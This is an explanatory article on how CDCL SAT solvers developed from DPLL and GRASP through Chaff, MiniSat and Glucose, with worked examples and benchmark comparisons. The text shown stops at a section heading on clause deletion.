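# Chaff, MiniSat and Glucose: how SAT solvers became fast, and how their progress is measured

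## What does a SAT solver do, and how did solvers work before Chaff?

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A SAT solver is a program that either finds such an assignment or proves that none exists. The best solvers today use a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and three programs, Chaff (2001), MiniSat (2003) and Glucose (2009), gave that method most of its present form. Solvers and computers both became much faster over the same years, so SAT is a good test case for how much of a field's progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

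SAT solvers take formulas in a standard form called conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or" (∨), and an assignment satisfies the clause by making at least one of them true. The formula joins its clauses by "and", so an assignment must satisfy all of them. For example, setting b and c to true satisfies (a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬b ∨ c), whatever a is. If the clause (¬c) is added, no assignment satisfies all four clauses, because c has to be false, so b has to be false, and then (a ∨ b) requires a to be true while (¬a ∨ b) requires it to be false. A formula given to a solver is called an instance.

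A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential time on every instance. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. NP-completeness also makes SAT useful. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, point out that many of the standard NP-complete problems translate into CNF in almost linear time, so one good solver can handle many kinds of problem.

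### Circuits and plans as clauses

Hardware verification is one example of translating a problem into clauses. Each wire in a circuit gets a variable. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses, (¬c ∨ a), (¬c ∨ b) and (c ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), which together hold exactly when c equals "a and b". To check that an optimised circuit still computes what the original did, an engineer encodes both circuits this way, gives them the same inputs and adds clauses requiring their outputs to differ. A satisfying assignment gives an input on which the new circuit is wrong. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the two circuits agree on every input, which simulation could not establish for a large design.

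Planning problems are encoded similarly, with a variable for each statement "action A happens at step t" and clauses for what each action requires and changes. A satisfying assignment is a plan, and if there is none, no plan of the chosen length exists. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) lists software model checking, bioinformatics, package dependencies and cryptography among the other uses.

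In verification, people usually hope to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, which rules out local search methods. These start from a full assignment and keep changing it to satisfy more clauses. They can find solutions very quickly but can never show that none exist. The solvers discussed here are all complete, meaning that given enough time they determine whether a formula is satisfiable.

Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2004), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*, note that a circuit diagram or a planning description has more visible structure than the flat list of clauses it is translated into. They got exponential speedups on some artificial families of formulas by using the original description to choose the order of guesses. General-purpose solvers mostly work without this information.

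### DPLL: guess, propagate, backtrack

Complete solvers descend from a search procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962, following earlier work by Davis and Hilary Putnam. The four initials give it the name DPLL. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, in *Chaff*, the 2001 paper that introduced the solver of that name, present it as a loop of three operations:

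1. **Decide.** Pick a variable that has no value yet and guess one. If every variable already has a value and no clause has failed, the formula is satisfiable and the search is over.
2. **Propagate.** Look for clauses in which all literals but one are false and the last has no value. That last literal has to be true, so set it, and repeat, since each new value may create more such clauses. This is unit propagation. It stops when nothing more follows, or when every literal of some clause is false, which is a conflict.
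3. **Backtrack.** After a conflict, go back to the most recent guess for which the search has tried only one value, undo everything that came after it, and try the other value. If no such guess remains, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Each variable also has a decision level, which is the number of guesses in effect when it received its value. A variable whose value follows from the third guess has level 3, and one whose value follows from the formula alone has level 0.

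Most of the pruning comes from propagation. One guess can force the values of hundreds of other variables, and a conflict high in the search tree lets the solver skip every assignment below it. However, the procedure undoes guesses in strict reverse order, whether or not they contributed to the conflict, and it doesn't record why each conflict occurred.

### GRASP: learning a clause from each conflict

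In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah presented GRASP, a solver that works out the cause of each conflict, adds it to the formula as a new clause, and uses that clause to decide how far to backtrack. Beame and colleagues trace the idea to artificial intelligence research of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programs turned the explanation of a failure into an extra constraint. GRASP tied the idea closely to unit propagation, so that the cause of a conflict could include variables the solver had deduced as well as those it had guessed.

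For example, suppose a formula has five clauses: (¬x1 ∨ x4), (¬x3 ∨ x5), (¬x5 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x6), (¬x5 ∨ x7) and (¬x6 ∨ ¬x7). The solver guesses that x1, x2 and x3 are true, in that order.

| Level | Guess | What propagation adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 true | x4 true, from (¬x1 ∨ x4) |
| 2 | x2 true | nothing |
| 3 | x3 true | x5 true, from (¬x3 ∨ x5); x6 true, from (¬x5 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x6); x7 true, from (¬x5 ∨ x7) |

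Now x6 and x7 are both true and (¬x6 ∨ ¬x7) has no true literal. That is the conflict.

The analysis works backwards from the failed clause by resolution, a rule of inference that takes one clause containing x and another containing ¬x and derives the clause made of all their other literals. The last variable to receive a value was x7, forced by the clause (¬x5 ∨ x7). Resolving that clause with the failed clause, (¬x6 ∨ ¬x7), removes x7 and leaves (¬x5 ∨ ¬x6). Both x5 and x6 belong to level 3, so the solver continues. The clause (¬x5 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x6) forced x6, and resolving with it removes x6 and leaves (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5). The solver stops there because x5 is the only remaining variable of level 3.

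So x4 and x5 cannot both be true. Adding this as a learned clause excludes no solution, because it follows from the original clauses. The learned clause lets propagation derive "x5 is false" immediately from "x4 is true", which it could never do with the original clauses alone.

The variable x5 is a unique implication point (UIP), meaning a variable of the current level that lies on every chain of implications from the latest guess to the conflict. One chain here runs from x3 through x5 and x6, and another from x3 through x5 and x7. The latest guess, x3, is always a UIP too, but x5 is nearer the conflict, so x5 is the first UIP. One more resolution step, with (¬x3 ∨ x5), would have produced (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4). That clause is also correct, but when x4 is true it rules out only x3, while (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) rules out x5 however x5 came to be true.

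The learned clause also determines how far back the solver jumps. Its two variables have levels 3 and 1, so the solver returns to level 1, the lowest level at which every literal except the one on x5 is already false. The jump undoes the guess x2, which played no part in the failure. At level 1, x4 is still true, so the learned clause makes x5 false, and (¬x3 ∨ x5) then makes x3 false. Only (¬x6 ∨ ¬x7) is left to satisfy, and any further guess will work.

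DPLL would have flipped x3 and done equally well on such a small formula. It does worse on a larger formula if the branch with x3 false also fails for reasons unrelated to x2, because it then flips x2, guesses x3 again and hits the same conflict. With twenty irrelevant guesses instead of one, it could repeat that conflict for each of their 2²⁰ combinations, over a million times.

GRASP did not work quite like this example. It recorded clauses for all the UIPs of a conflict and at first stayed at the conflict's level, where the new clauses forced the latest guess to its opposite value. It jumped only if that produced another conflict. In an example from Marques-Silva and Sakallah's *GRASP* (the 1999 journal version), the second conflict depends only on guesses at levels 1 to 3, so the solver goes from level 6 straight back to level 3. Stopping at the first UIP and jumping after every conflict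 came with Chaff. Zhang, Madigan and colleagues, from the Chaff team, compared the alternatives in *Efficient Conflict Driven Learning in a Boolean Satisfiability Solver*. According to Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, stopping at the first UIP became standard because that UIP is guaranteed to allow the longest jump.

*GRASP*, the original conference paper (Marques Silva and Sakallah, 1996), compared its solver, which used learning, with two strong solvers of the day, POSIT and TEGUS, giving each 10,000 seconds per formula. GRASP solved all 149 formulas from one family of circuit-testing problems in a total of about 126 seconds, while POSIT solved 64 of them and TEGUS 53. On one small puzzle formula, GRASP took 0.41 seconds, compared with 175 for POSIT and 652 for TEGUS. It backtracked 147 times on that formula, and 98 of those backtracks jumped over at least one level, the longest over 17.

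The gain was far from universal. On ten instances that encode a parity problem, POSIT needed 72 seconds in total and GRASP 9,844. Learned clauses take up memory and slow down propagation, so GRASP kept only those of at most 20 literals in these tests. Experiments in the journal version showed that keeping longer clauses continued to reduce the number of backtracks, but beyond about 30 literals the running time on the circuit formulas rose again. GRASP's developers acknowledged that the overhead could be a drawback in some applications and suggested using it on instances that simpler solvers had failed to solve. Learning made the search much smaller, but each step was still slow, mainly because of propagation.

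### What proof theory adds

Resolution is also a proof system. A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is a list of clauses, each taken from the formula or derived from two earlier ones, ending in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Every complete run of DPLL on an unsatisfiable formula corresponds to a resolution proof of the same size, but the proof is tree-like, meaning that each derived clause is used in only one later step and must be derived again if it is needed again. A learned clause is a derived clause that the solver keeps for reuse. Beame and colleagues proved that this reuse allows exponentially shorter proofs for some formulas. They also showed that a variant of clause learning is as powerful as unrestricted resolution when it can restart any number of times, undoing all guesses but keeping the learned clauses.

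Their variant differed from real solvers in some respects. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2009) removed those differences in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts* and proved that solvers which learn clauses in the standard way can reproduce any resolution proof with at most a polynomial increase in length. Beame and Sabharwal report in *Non-Restarting SAT Solvers with Simple Preprocessing Can Efficiently Simulate Resolution* that this construction can require on the order of n⁴ new clauses for each clause of the original proof.

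A larger limitation is that the theorem assumes ideal guesses. It shows that a short run exists, but not how a solver would find it. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2011) dropped this assumption in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* and let the solver guess at random. If a formula with n variables has a resolution proof in which no clause exceeds k literals, then after on the order of k² ln(kn) n²ᵏ⁺¹ conflicts, such a solver has detected unsatisfiability with probability at least one half. This bound is polynomial for fixed k, but it is already about n⁵ for k = 2. Their proof also requires that the solver never delete a learned clause, while real solvers delete them all the time.

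The same correspondence also limits what CDCL can do. If every step a solver takes is a resolution step, it cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable without producing a resolution proof, and some formulas have no short ones. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n pigeons do not fit into n − 1 boxes if each box holds only one. The formula claims that they do fit, with a variable for each pair of pigeon and box, and a person can see by counting that it is unsatisfiable. Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof, and the length in fact grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Better guesses or faster propagation cannot avoid this growth, but Haken noted that extended resolution, a stronger system that may introduce new variables as abbreviations, has proofs of polynomial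 length.

Lower bounds of this kind apply only to unsatisfiable formulas, since a solver may always find a satisfying assignment of a satisfiable one by a lucky guess. They also concern formulas that mathematicians chose for their difficulty. Buss and Nordström report that no existing solver can solve some formulas with only a few hundred variables, while industrial instances with millions of variables are often routine. They add that there is no good theoretical explanation of why the industrial instances are so easy. The speedups after GRASP are therefore gains on instances that arise in practice, and the worst case has not improved.

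Researchers usually measure such gains at the SAT Competition, a regular contest that Laurent Simon and Daniel Le Berre started in 2002. Solvers run on the same instances and hardware under a time limit, recently 5,000 seconds per instance. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) reports that in recent years at least three quarters of the instances were new and that no research group supplied more than 14 of the 400.

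## Why was Chaff ten to a hundred times faster on hard instances?

Chaff, which a group centred on Princeton University presented in June 2001, kept GRASP's method of learning a clause from each conflict. Its main change was to make each step faster. Moskewicz and colleagues had observed that on most problems solvers spent more than 90% of their running time on unit propagation, so they redesigned propagation and added a new rule for choosing guesses that took very little computation. They reported that on difficult problems Chaff was ten to a hundred times faster than GRASP and SATO, another leading solver of the time.

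If propagation takes exactly 90% of a solver's running time, making it instantaneous would speed up the same search only tenfold. For a hundredfold speedup, either propagation would have to take at least 99% of the time or the search would have to be smaller.

### Propagation with counters

Propagation has to detect when all but one of a clause's literals are false. GRASP and many other solvers kept a counter of false literals for each clause, and a list for each variable of the clauses that contain it. When a variable receives a value, the solver goes through its list and updates the counters. When the counter of an N-literal clause reaches N − 1, the clause may force a value.

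Most of these updates don't help the solver find a forced value. A clause of 100 literals cannot force a value until 99 of them are false, but the solver also visits it when each of the first 98 becomes false. When the solver backtracks, it has to visit the clause again to lower the counter.

*Searching for Truth* (Zhang, 2003), a doctoral thesis by one of Chaff's developers, calculates how many counter updates are needed. In a formula with n variables and m clauses averaging l literals, each variable occurs lm/n times on average. GRASP kept a second counter for true literals, so assigning a variable took about lm/n updates, and undoing the assignment took as many again. Learning increases the number of updates because learned clauses tend to be long. In one processor-verification formula Zhang tested, the original clauses averaged 2.8 literals and the learned ones averaged 426.

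### Two watched literals

Chaff has no such counters. It watches two non-false literals in each clause and looks at the clause only when one of them becomes false. Until then, the clause has at least two literals that are not false, so it can neither force a value nor cause a conflict. The solver maintains the invariant that neither watched literal is false while the clause could still come to force a value.

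When a watched literal does become false, the solver searches the rest of the clause, and there are two cases:

1. Some unwatched literal is not false. The solver watches that one instead, which restores the invariant.
2. All the unwatched literals are false. The other watched literal is then the only one that can satisfy the clause. If it has no value, propagation makes it true. If it is already true, there is nothing to do, and if it is false, the solver has found a conflict.

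The solver doesn't have to change which literals it watches when it backtracks, so it can erase a variable's value without looking at any clause. In the second case it keeps watching a false literal, but that literal was among the last in the clause to become false. Backtracking erases the latest values first, so it cannot erase the values of the unwatched literals without also erasing the value of the watched one.

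Moskewicz and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the clause (¬v1 ∨ v4 ∨ ¬v7 ∨ v11 ∨ v12 ∨ v15). *Method and system for efficient implementation of boolean satisfiability*, a patent application by Moskewicz, Madigan and Malik (2003), describes the steps in words. The solver starts by watching ¬v1 and v15. The last two columns below show how many times it must access this clause with watched literals and with a single counter of false literals.

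| Event | Watched afterwards | Visits, watching | Visits, counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 becomes true | v4, v15 | 1 | 1 |
| v15 becomes false | v4, v12 | 1 | 1 |
| v7 becomes true, v11 false | v4, v12 | 0 | 2 |
| v4 becomes false, which forces v12 to be true | v4, v12 | 1 | 1 |
| A conflict elsewhere; all these variables except v1 lose their values | v4, v12 | 0 | 4 |
| v7 becomes false, v12 true | v4, v12 | 0 | 0 |
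| v4 becomes false | ¬v7, v12 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **10** |

With GRASP's two counters the total would be 14, because the solver would also record each time a literal became true or stopped being true. The example slightly favors Chaff, because the solver happened to choose v12 as the new literal to watch when v15 became false. If it had chosen ¬v7 or v11, it would have needed at least one more visit on the next line.

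The table also shows why repeating an assignment takes less work. If v15 became false again after the conflict, the solver would not visit this clause, because it now watches v12 instead. Moskewicz and colleagues considered this important because fetching clauses from memory was the main bottleneck in most solvers. Chaff also stored all its clauses in one large array, while GRASP used linked structures scattered through memory, which made the processor wait more often for data.

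SATO already tracked two literals per clause, the head and the tail. They start at opposite ends of the clause and move only towards each other during propagation, and every literal outside them must be false. This saves most of the visits during propagation but not those during backtracking. In the example, SATO's tail would have moved from v15 to v12. After the conflict v15 has no value, so its literal, which is outside the tail, is no longer false and SATO has to move the tail back. Undoing a value therefore takes about as much work as setting it.

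To measure the difference, Zhang modified zchaff, Princeton's version of the solver, so that it followed the same search path whichever propagation scheme it used. On twelve formulas, the whole solver ran 2 to 17 times faster with watched literals than with GRASP's two counters. It ran roughly 2 to 7 times faster than with the head and tail scheme, although Zhang warned that the version of that scheme in the test might not be the best possible. Watched literals made it only 1.4 to 3.5 times faster than a more careful counter scheme did, which used one counter per clause and kept all the counters next to each other in memory.

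The advantage of watched literals also depends on learning. In *Building State-of-the-Art SAT Solvers* (2002), Lynce and Marques-Silva tested 15 formulas with a single Java program in which they could switch techniques on and off. Without learning, the program solved only three formulas within 3,000 seconds, and counters were slightly faster than watched literals on those three. With learning, watched literals were about four to six times faster on the same three formulas. In their explanation, counters suit short clauses, which most original clauses are, and watched literals suit the long clauses that come from conflicts.

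### VSIDS: guessing from recent conflicts

One of the most popular rules for choosing a guess was dynamic largest individual sum (DLIS), which picks the literal that occurs in the most clauses not yet satisfied. The solver must therefore track which clauses are satisfied as it assigns and unassigns variables. A solver with counters already has this information, but one with watched literals does not, because it doesn't check most clauses when it assigns a variable.

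Chaff's rule, variable state independent decaying sum (VSIDS), does without it:

1. Every literal has a counter that starts at zero.
2. When the solver adds a clause to the formula, it raises the counter of each literal in that clause by one.
3. For each guess, it takes the literal with the highest counter among the variables without a value, and makes it true.
4. It breaks ties at random, unless the user configures it otherwise.
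5. At intervals it divides all the counters by a constant.

The counters don't depend on the variables' current values, so the solver updates them only when it learns a clause and at the periodic divisions. On hard problems most clauses are learned ones, so the counters mainly reflect conflicts, and the division makes old conflicts count for less. Suppose the constant is 2, and compare a literal p that was common in early conflicts with a literal q that appears in later ones:

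| Period | New clauses with p | New clauses with q | Counter of p | Counter of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The solver halves both counters between periods. By the end of the third period it ranks q above p, although p has occurred in twice as many learned clauses overall. A clause from one period ago counts half as much as a new one, and a clause from ten periods ago about a thousandth as much.

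Moskewicz and colleagues compared rules for choosing guesses by running time, whereas researchers had often compared them by the number of guesses a solver needed. They argued that a short sequence of guesses can trigger more propagation than a long one, and that a rule that chooses well may take too long to compute. VSIDS made Chaff an order of magnitude faster on all the most difficult problems and did not hurt its performance on the simpler ones. On some difficult instances, Chaff still spent about 10% of its time choosing guesses, with another 10% on conflict analysis and 80% on propagation.

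VSIDS and watched literals also work well together, as the patent application explains. VSIDS changes its ranking of literals slowly, so after backtracking the solver will probably make many of the same guesses again. By then it has mostly stopped watching the literals that those guesses make false, so repeating the guesses requires visiting few clauses.

### Restarts and clause deletion

Chaff restarts its search from time to time so that it can reconsider early guesses in light of what it has learned. It keeps the learned clauses and the VSIDS counters, so it does not simply repeat the same search, and it can add a little randomness to the first few guesses. With default settings, Chaff could restart thousands of times on a hard instance. Its developers were not sure how much restarts mattered, and reported that they could often get similar results without them.

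Chaff also has to delete learned clauses, or it would run out of memory. GRASP limited their length, whereas Chaff uses a measure of relevance and marks a clause as deleted the first time more than N of its literals become unassigned, where N is usually between 100 and 200. At the moment of a conflict, every literal in the learned clause is false and has a known decision level, so Chaff can calculate immediately how far back the search must go to meet this condition. It recovers the memory from deleted clauses later, in an occasional clean-up. A clause of N literals or fewer never meets the condition, so Chaff keeps many clauses that GRASP would have rejected.

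Restarts and deletion together could make a solver incomplete, because it might delete the clauses it had learned and repeat the same search forever. By default, Chaff prevents this by lengthening the interval between restarts each time. Raising N slowly would also work.

### What the developers measured

Moskewicz and colleagues ran Chaff, GRASP and SATO on nearly a thousand formulas, using a machine with four 336 MHz UltraSparc II processors. They tried two sets of options each for GRASP and SATO and reported the better result for each family of formulas. They ran Chaff with its default settings on every family except one, which needed a different parameter.

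Solving times were close on most of the older DIMACS benchmarks, a standard collection from the 1990s. On 50 formulas of the jnh family, for example, SATO took 0.7 seconds in total and Chaff took 0.6. On another family, SATO took 1.3 seconds and Chaff took 6.2. Chaff was clearly faster on the ten larger parity problems, which it solved in 43 seconds, compared with 256 for SATO. GRASP timed out on seven of those ten after 100 seconds each.

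The large differences appeared on formulas that Miroslav Velev had collected at Carnegie Mellon University from the verification of microprocessor designs. The table gives total seconds, including runs that reached the time limit. The limit was usually 1,000 seconds per formula, but 100 for GRASP on SSS 1.0 and for SATO on SSS 1.0a.

| Family (formulas) | GRASP | SATO | Chaff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS 1.0 (48) | 770; 5 aborted | 16,795; 5 aborted | 48; none aborted |
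| SSS 1.0a (8) | 6,031; 6 aborted | 790; 6 aborted | 20; none aborted |
| SSS-SAT 1.0 (100) | not competitive | 33,708; 32 of 41 tried aborted | 457; none aborted |
| FVP-UNSAT 1.0 (4) | 2,018; 2 of 3 tried aborted | 2,007; 2 of 3 tried aborted | 735; none aborted |
| VLIW-SAT 1.0 (100) | 19 of 20 tried aborted | 19 of 20 tried aborted | 3,143; none aborted |

On SSS 1.0, Chaff was 16 times faster than GRASP and 350 times faster than SATO. These ratios are lower bounds because aborted runs are counted only up to the time limit. On VLIW-SAT, each rival took at least 19,000 seconds on 20 formulas, an average of at least 950 seconds each. Chaff averaged 31 seconds, so it was at least about 30 times faster if those 20 formulas are typical of the 100. On FVP-UNSAT, the lower bound on the speedup is less than a factor of three.

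One reservation about the comparison with GRASP is that other researchers had published better results on some of the same formulas, using a newer version of the solver with randomised restarts. Moskewicz and colleagues could not reproduce all of these results because they did not have the configuration files. They estimated from the published figures that Chaff was still a hundred times faster on the hard unsatisfiable instances and at least ten times faster on the satisfiable ones.

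### Was it engineering?

In their conclusion, Moskewicz and colleagues attribute the speedup to "efficient engineering of the key steps" rather than to sophisticated learning strategies. Their experiments can't establish this, because Chaff differed from GRASP in many ways, including some details of conflict analysis. Testing the claim requires a single solver whose parts can be removed one at a time.

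Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, did this with MiniSat 2.2.0, a later solver that combines all of these techniques. They collected 1,000 formulas from 12 application areas and made ten versions of each by shuffling its variables and clauses, since a solver's running time can depend on their order. Each configuration thus had 10,000 runs, each limited to 1,000 seconds.

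| Configuration | Runs solved | Fewer than with everything on |
|---|---|---|
| All features on | 9,068 | |
| No restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Counters in place of watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| Random guesses in place of VSIDS | 7,325 | 1,743 |
| DLIS in place of VSIDS | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| No clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Clause learning mattered most by a wide margin, and GRASP had it five years before Chaff. The test put the version without learning at a slight extra disadvantage, because that version also could not jump back over several levels and still had to analyse every conflict to update the VSIDS counters. Even so, Chaff's engineering could help as much as it did only because clause learning was already in place, which agrees with Lynce and Marques-Silva's earlier finding for watched literals.

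Of Chaff's two main additions, VSIDS made the larger difference here. Watched literals can fairly be called engineering, but that describes only part of VSIDS's advantage. Katebi and colleagues give two reasons why VSIDS beats DLIS: it takes much less computation, and it concentrates on recent conflicts. The row for random guesses helps to separate the two. Random guessing takes almost no computation, and it beat DLIS overall, although DLIS solved 477 runs on which random guessing failed. VSIDS solved 1,743 more runs than random guessing did. Savings in computation can't explain that gap, so it must come mostly from better guesses, which make the search smaller.

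The 7% loss of solved runs without watched literals probably understates their effect on speed. A run that takes 50 seconds instead of 5 still counts as solved, and Katebi and colleagues included easy formulas so that every configuration would finish some. The loss is therefore compatible with the slowdowns of ten times or more that Zhang measured on some formulas. Watched literals and clause learning helped consistently across the benchmarks, while VSIDS and restarts were more variable. On formulas from term rewriting, for example, MiniSat solved 446 runs without restarts and 420 with them.

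How much each part matters also depends on the kind of formula. Replacing VSIDS with DLIS cut the number of solved runs from 237 to 22 on the cryptography formulas, while both versions solved all 1,000 runs on circuit testing. The effect was in between on hardware verification, where Chaff had its greatest success. MiniSat solved 1,984 of 2,000 runs there with everything on, 1,934 with counters, 1,700 with DLIS and 1,413 without learning.

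## What did MiniSat and Glucose add to Chaff's design?

Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, wrote MiniSat so that other people could read it and build on it. Chaff had shown how fast CDCL could be, but published descriptions of such solvers left out many details that an implementer needs. Eén and Sörensson recall in *An Extensible SAT-solver* (2003) that they had to study the source code of zChaff and another solver, Limmat, before they understood the tricks well enough to write their own solver. The first MiniSat had fewer than 600 lines of C++, not counting comments, when other solvers could have as many as ten thousand.

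The short program was also fast. With a limit of ten minutes per instance, MiniSat solved 158 of 177 instances, compared with 157 for BerkMin, another leading solver, and 147 for zChaff. Eén and Sörensson had used the same instances to tune Satzoo, one of the two solvers they simplified to make MiniSat, so the test probably favoured MiniSat a little. Its lead of one instance over BerkMin is too small to show that it was the better solver.

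### Solving a series of related formulas

Many applications have to solve a series of similar formulas. A planner looking for the shortest plan checks whether a plan of one step exists, then a plan of two steps, and so on, and most of the clauses stay the same. A solver that starts afresh each time has to relearn the same facts.

MiniSat lets the calling program add clauses between calls and pass a list of assumptions with each call. An assumption is a literal that has to be true for that call only. The solver sets the assumptions before its first guess and never backtracks past them. If they cannot all hold, it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable under these assumptions and undoes them before the next call.

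Learned clauses remain valid from one call to the next because MiniSat treats an assumption as a guess and does not add it to the formula. For example, if b leads to a conflict under the assumption a, the solver learns (¬a ∨ ¬b), which follows from the formula whether or not a holds.

Assumptions also let a program withdraw a clause. The planner needs "the goal holds at step 5" only while it is looking for a five-step plan. It can add the clause (¬s ∨ goal at step 5), where s is a new variable, and assume s for that one call. Without the assumption, the solver can satisfy the clause by making s false.

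### Exponential VSIDS

Chaff kept a VSIDS counter for each literal and divided all the counters at intervals, so a conflict just before a division counted much less than one just after it. MiniSat keeps one number per variable, called its activity, and increases it whenever the variable occurs in a new learned clause. After every conflict, it multiplies all activities by the same constant factor. If the factor is 0.95, an increase from 14 conflicts ago counts about half as much as a new one, because 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. This version is called exponential VSIDS.

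Multiplying thousands of activities after every conflict would be slow, so MiniSat leaves the old activities unchanged and makes each new increase larger than the last, by a factor of 1/0.95 in this example. This gives the same ranking because only the ratios between activities matter. MiniSat has to scale the activities down only when they approach the largest number the computer can represent. It also keeps the variables sorted by activity at all times, so it always picks the most active one, whereas Chaff sorted them periodically.

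Since x and ¬x share one activity, the solver needs a separate rule for which value to try first. Most later solvers use phase saving, which Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche introduced in 2007. They first try the value each variable had most recently. This lets them quickly return to roughly the same assignment after a restart, so restarts lose much less progress.

### Shorter clauses and smaller formulas

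MiniSat 1.13, from 2005, shortens each learned clause before storing it. Suppose conflict analysis produces (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c), and the formula contains (¬a ∨ b). Whenever a is true, b is true, so the literal ¬b adds nothing. Resolving the two clauses removes it and leaves (¬a ∨ ¬c), which excludes more assignments and can force a value sooner.

The solver finds such literals by looking at the clause that forced each variable. Here (¬a ∨ b) forced b, and its other literal, ¬a, is already in the learned clause, so the solver can remove ¬b. It can also follow longer chains. If a had forced d through (¬a ∨ d), and d had forced b through (¬d ∨ b), the solver could trace b back to a and still remove ¬b.

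In 2005 Eén and Armin Biere presented SatELite, a preprocessor that shrinks the original formula before the search starts. Its main technique is variable elimination. For example, if a variable x occurs only in (x ∨ a), (x ∨ b) and (¬x ∨ c), resolving each clause that contains x with the one that contains ¬x gives (a ∨ c) and (b ∨ c), which can replace the original three clauses. Any solution of the smaller formula can be extended with a value for x. If a and b are both true, x can be false. Otherwise c must be true, so x can be true.

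Davis and Putnam's procedure of 1960 eliminated every variable this way, which can make a formula grow enormously. SatELite eliminates a variable only when the number of clauses does not increase. Formulas translated from circuits have many such variables, because the translation creates a variable for each wire and most of these variables appear in only a few clauses. SatELite and MiniSat together won the industrial category of the 2005 SAT Competition under the name SatELiteGTI. MiniSat 2 then included variable elimination.

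### A base for other solvers

MiniSat's web page offers the code under the MIT licence, which lets people use it freely, including in commercial products. MiniSat 2.0 also won SAT-Race 2006, a smaller contest with 100 instances, and the SAT-Race *Results* (2006) list two other entrants with MiniSat in their names. Anyone with a new idea could therefore start from one of the best solvers and change a few dozen lines.

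The SAT Competition encouraged people to build on MiniSat by running a MiniSat Hack Track in 2009, 2011 and 2013 for solvers made by small changes to it. The organisers later repeated the track with Glucose as the base, to make it easier for students to enter and to see how far minor changes could improve a solver (*Glucose Hack Track*, 2018). A common base also makes experiments easier to interpret, since two solvers that share most of their code differ in only a few known ways.

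### Which learned clauses are worth keeping?

Glucose began as a modified version of MiniSat in which Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon changed how the solver decides which learned clauses to delete. Keeping too many slows down propagation, but the solver loses the benefit of learning if it deletes too many.

MiniSat ranks learned clauses by activity, which rises when a clause takes part in conflict analysis. In *Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers* (2009), Audemard and Simon objected that a clause that was useful in the past may not be useful again. Solvers allowed for this by letting the number of stored clauses grow exponentially. On one hard unsatisfiable formula with about 50,000 variables, MiniSat deleted learned clauses only twice in 2,000 seconds, and its propagation slowed badly.

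Their alternative came from observing MiniSat's searches. For 199 benchmarks, they recorded the decision level of each conflict, up to two million conflicts per run, and fitted a straight line to the levels. The line sloped downwards on 167 benchmarks, or 83%. For the runs that MiniSat finished, they extended the line to level zero, which it reached at between 0.9 and 8.3 times the number of conflicts MiniSat had needed. The fit uses data from the whole run, so it cannot predict solving time in advance, but it suggested to them that useful clauses are those that help to reduce the number of decision levels.

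Literal block distance (LBD) is meant to identify such clauses. The LBD of a learned clause is the number of different decision levels among its literals when the solver learns it. A six-literal clause with levels 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 9 has an LBD of 3. A four-literal clause with levels 1, 4, 6 and 9 has an LBD of 4, so Glucose ranks it below the longer clause. Variables assigned at the same level often depend on each other and will probably be assigned together again, so the six-literal clause behaves much like a clause of three literals.

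Audemard and Simon call a clause with an LBD of 2 a glue clause. Learning at the first UIP leaves exactly one literal from the level of the conflict, so all the other literals of a glue clause come from a single earlier level. The clause "glues" the one literal to the others. The clause (¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) from the worked GRASP example is a glue clause, with literals from levels 1 and 3.

LBD gives another reason why stopping at the first UIP works well, since no other UIP of the same conflict gives a clause with a lower LBD. To continue past the first UIP, the solver has to resolve with the clause that forced some variable. That clause always contains another variable of the same level as the forced one, so each extra step can add levels to the learned clause but never remove one.

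To test the measure, Audemard and Simon counted how often MiniSat used each learned clause on the SAT-Race 2006 benchmarks. The table gives the average number of uses per clause.

| Value of the measure | LBD: propagations | LBD: conflict analyses | Length: propagations | Length: conflict analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 202 | 1,827 | 209 | 2,452 |
| 3 | 50 | 295 | 127 | 884 |
| 4 | 26 | 136 | 46 | 305 |
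| 5 | 19 | 80 | 33 | 195 |

On average, a very short clause was used more often than a clause with an equally low LBD. Selecting clauses by length, however, misses useful long ones, since a clause with hundreds of literals can have a very small LBD. Glue clauses accounted for 40% of all propagations by learned clauses, and two-literal clauses for 20%. Every learned clause of two literals is also a glue clause, so about half of the propagations by glue clauses came from longer clauses that a strict length limit would have discarded.

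### Deleting half the clauses, again and again

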